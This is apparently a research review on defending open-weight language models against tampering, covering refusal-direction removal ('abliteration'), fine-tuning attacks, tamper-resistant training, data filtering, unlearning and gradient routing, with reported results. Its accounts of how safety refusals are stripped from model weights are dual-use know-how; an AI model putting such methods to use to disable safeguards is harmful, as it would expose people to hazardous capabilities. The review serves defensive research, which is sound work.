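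To test the effect on a model, the researcher trained OLMo to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the first version of each model that refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings gave the refusal activations a higher stable rank, and removing the difference-of-means direction reduced refusals less. The researcher didn't test removing several directions at once, and calls varied refusals "unlikely a complete defense".

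In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues changed the whole response instead of its opening. "Abliteration" is a common name for projecting the refusal direction out of the weights. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary exchanges to preserve the models' other abilities. Before abliteration, all the models refused at least 93% of harmful requests.

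| Model | Refusals after removal, ordinary model | Refusals after removal, extended refusals | General knowledge before and after removal, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

These differences are large, but the scoring may exaggerate them. Another language model classified each answer as safe or unsafe, so an answer that gave only the harmless overview would presumably count as a refusal.

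The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the hardened models keep refusing because harmful and harmless requests stay further apart in their activations. The hardened Llama model did lose less of its original separation after removal than the ordinary one. But the averages of the two groups were then 61 apart in the hardened model and 83 apart in the ordinary one, which had mostly stopped refusing.

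Another approach, from *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), is to hide the refusal direction. The method edits the weights to replace the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes, then adjusts the layers that take them as input so that the model behaves as before. After the refusal direction was removed, the defence improved the refusal score by only 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B. In Gemma-2-9B it improved the score by 14.70 points, but the model lost more of its general ability and gave harmful answers about as often as without the defence.

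Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their extended-refusal models only against the removal of single directions. Fine-tuning defeated every hardened model in TamperBench, so someone should test extended refusals against fine-tuning before relying on them. Protecting a safety subspace during fine-tuning is also hard, because Ponkshe and colleagues found no such subspace that was separate from general learning.

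### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can also make tampering part of the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They first apply an ordinary safeguard to a model with weights θ. They then repeatedly simulate short fine-tuning attacks and adjust θ to minimise

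λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L₁ is high if the attack has succeeded, L₂ is high if the model has lost general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of an attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the tampered weights and applies it to the original ones.

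The choice of L₁ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell. Rewarding the tampered model for being uncertain about its next word worked better, and eventually obstructed the simulated attacks throughout.

The table shows Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the WMDP questions after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. Guessing gives 25%.

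| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

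An average over 26 attacks can also overstate how well the defense works, because someone who wants the knowledge needs only one attack to succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones.

Later tests were less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* uses several case studies to caution against relying too much on current methods of this kind. In TamperBench, the published TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored 18% on general knowledge, compared with the undefended model's 45%. About 8 points of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered average harmfulness after deliberate attacks from 0.85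 to 0.79 in one and had no effect in the other two.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but the most that other researchers have confirmed is several hundred steps. This is a reason to treat any figure from a defence's own developers as an upper limit.

### Leaving the knowledge out

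If safeguards fail because the model still has the knowledge, the obvious remedy is to leave that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text that could help with biological weapons. A simple filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In some versions, a small classifier then identified flagged documents that were harmless enough to keep. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

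O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, but it didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

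Multiple-choice tests can overstate such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested the models without showing the options together. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

However, filtered models could use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

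In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that skill may stop being an obstacle too, once people can get an AI model to do the engineering, which would leave mostly cost.

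### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow recovery?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the filtering result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step.

One of their examples has two weights, a and b. The input x is +1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs abx. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero. With a squared-error loss of ½(ab − 1)², the gradient for a is b(ab − 1) = −1, so one step of size 1 sets a to 1 and solves the task. If a and b are both 0, the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights. The two models behave identically and contain equally little information about the answer, but only the first can relearn the task.

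Developers can often rewrite a network's weights in many forms that produce the same outputs but respond differently to training. Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rewriting to O'Brien and colleagues' models, using three runs of 293 steps for each version.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
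| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit of filtering is an artifact of how the weights are written. That seems too strong. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model still did worse than the unfiltered one, although three runs are too few to be sure of the difference. A fair comparison would also use the fastest-learning form of both models. And if they used the full WMDP question set, some of the improvement could come from learning shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer.

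The experiment is more damaging to step counts as a measure of resistance, since the same model can look fragile or robust depending on the form of its weights. The relearning ratio has the same problem. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues made small BERT models unlearn a task. The unlearned models needed 252 steps on average to recover, whereas a model that had never learned the task needed 75. A ratio of about 3.4 would normally suggest that nothing useful remained. But one of the unlearned models, which had taken 280 steps, took only 25 after they rewrote its weights. To be reliable, the ratio would have to compare each model in the form that learns fastest.

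So removing knowledge doesn't guarantee tamper resistance, but it is the only approach so far with evidence that it can withstand thousands of training steps. However fast a model learns, someone still has to supply the facts it is missing.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering requires a developer to sort all the training data and train the model from scratch. Lee and colleagues, whose small models relearned Korean suspiciously fast, found a way to avoid the sorting. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then trained a second network from random weights to copy the first model's outputs. The second network learns only from those outputs. Knowledge that was merely blocked never reaches them, so it shouldn't carry over.

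The copies relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never learned the skill. The result depended on the quality of the unlearning. In the arithmetic test, copying worked least well after RMU, which left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% on those it was meant to keep solving. The best method left 1.3% and 80%.

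Copying into an empty network costs about as much as training one, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of θ to erase. They then trained the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. Larger values of α made the model more resistant to relearning, but it took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the trained model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for 0.01% of the data.

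On the WMDP questions, the method made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to tampering but lowered its general knowledge score by 4.88% on average. Other methods could match this trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

A developer could use the same approach after a projection. If removing two directions stops a model from judging syllogisms correctly, the outputs used to train a fresh network should contain correct verdicts no more often than chance. This would work only if the edited model guessed, because a network trained on reliably wrong answers could still learn to tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones. No one seems to have tried copying a model after a low-rank projection.

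### Can a developer have both?

A developer would like a dangerous skill to sit in one small part of the network, where it is easy to find, check and delete. A safeguard in published weights should instead be spread so widely that removing it ruins the model.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to confine a skill to one part of a network during training. It multiplies the gradients in chosen parts of the network by numbers that depend on the training example, usually 0 or 1. For example, texts on virology could update only one block of neurons, while other texts update the rest. The developer could delete that block before publishing the model. Unlike projecting out the result of a computation, this would remove the weights that perform it, provided that the other neurons haven't learned virology from texts that weren't labelled as such.

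There are good reasons to think the two aims are compatible. The OLMo experiment suggests that the wording of the training data partly determines how many directions refusal uses. A developer can choose that wording without changing how the model stores knowledge of biology. Skills and dispositions also need different treatment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can learn or express without specialised knowledge.

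However, removing knowledge might weaken a safeguard that depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. Those researchers suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. If so, a developer should delete the details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous but keep the general idea that doing so is harmful. It is unclear how cleanly a network can separate the two.

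A widely spread safeguard is also harder for the developer to inspect or correct. Removing a single direction lowered the hardened Llama-2-7B's general-knowledge score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the ordinary version. The larger drop may deter an attacker, but it would also hinder a developer trying to fix a model that refuses too much. On a hosted model, where outsiders can't edit the weights, a refusal mechanism that uses one easily monitored direction may be preferable.

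Deleting a confined skill doesn't prevent someone from training it back in. The network would retain general knowledge of biology, and Rosati and colleagues' two-weight example shows how much a model's existing structure can speed up relearning.

It seems possible for a model to have both dangerous knowledge that is easy to remove and refusals that are hard to remove, as long as the knowledge is specific and the developer deletes it before publishing the weights. The refusals are the harder part, since no published method of spreading refusal through a network seems to have survived thorough fine-tuning tests. An experimenter could try both in a small model by routing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill into a removable block and training varied refusals everywhere else. After deleting the block, the experimenter could measure how fast the skill returns and whether the refusals survive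 both projection and fine-tuning.
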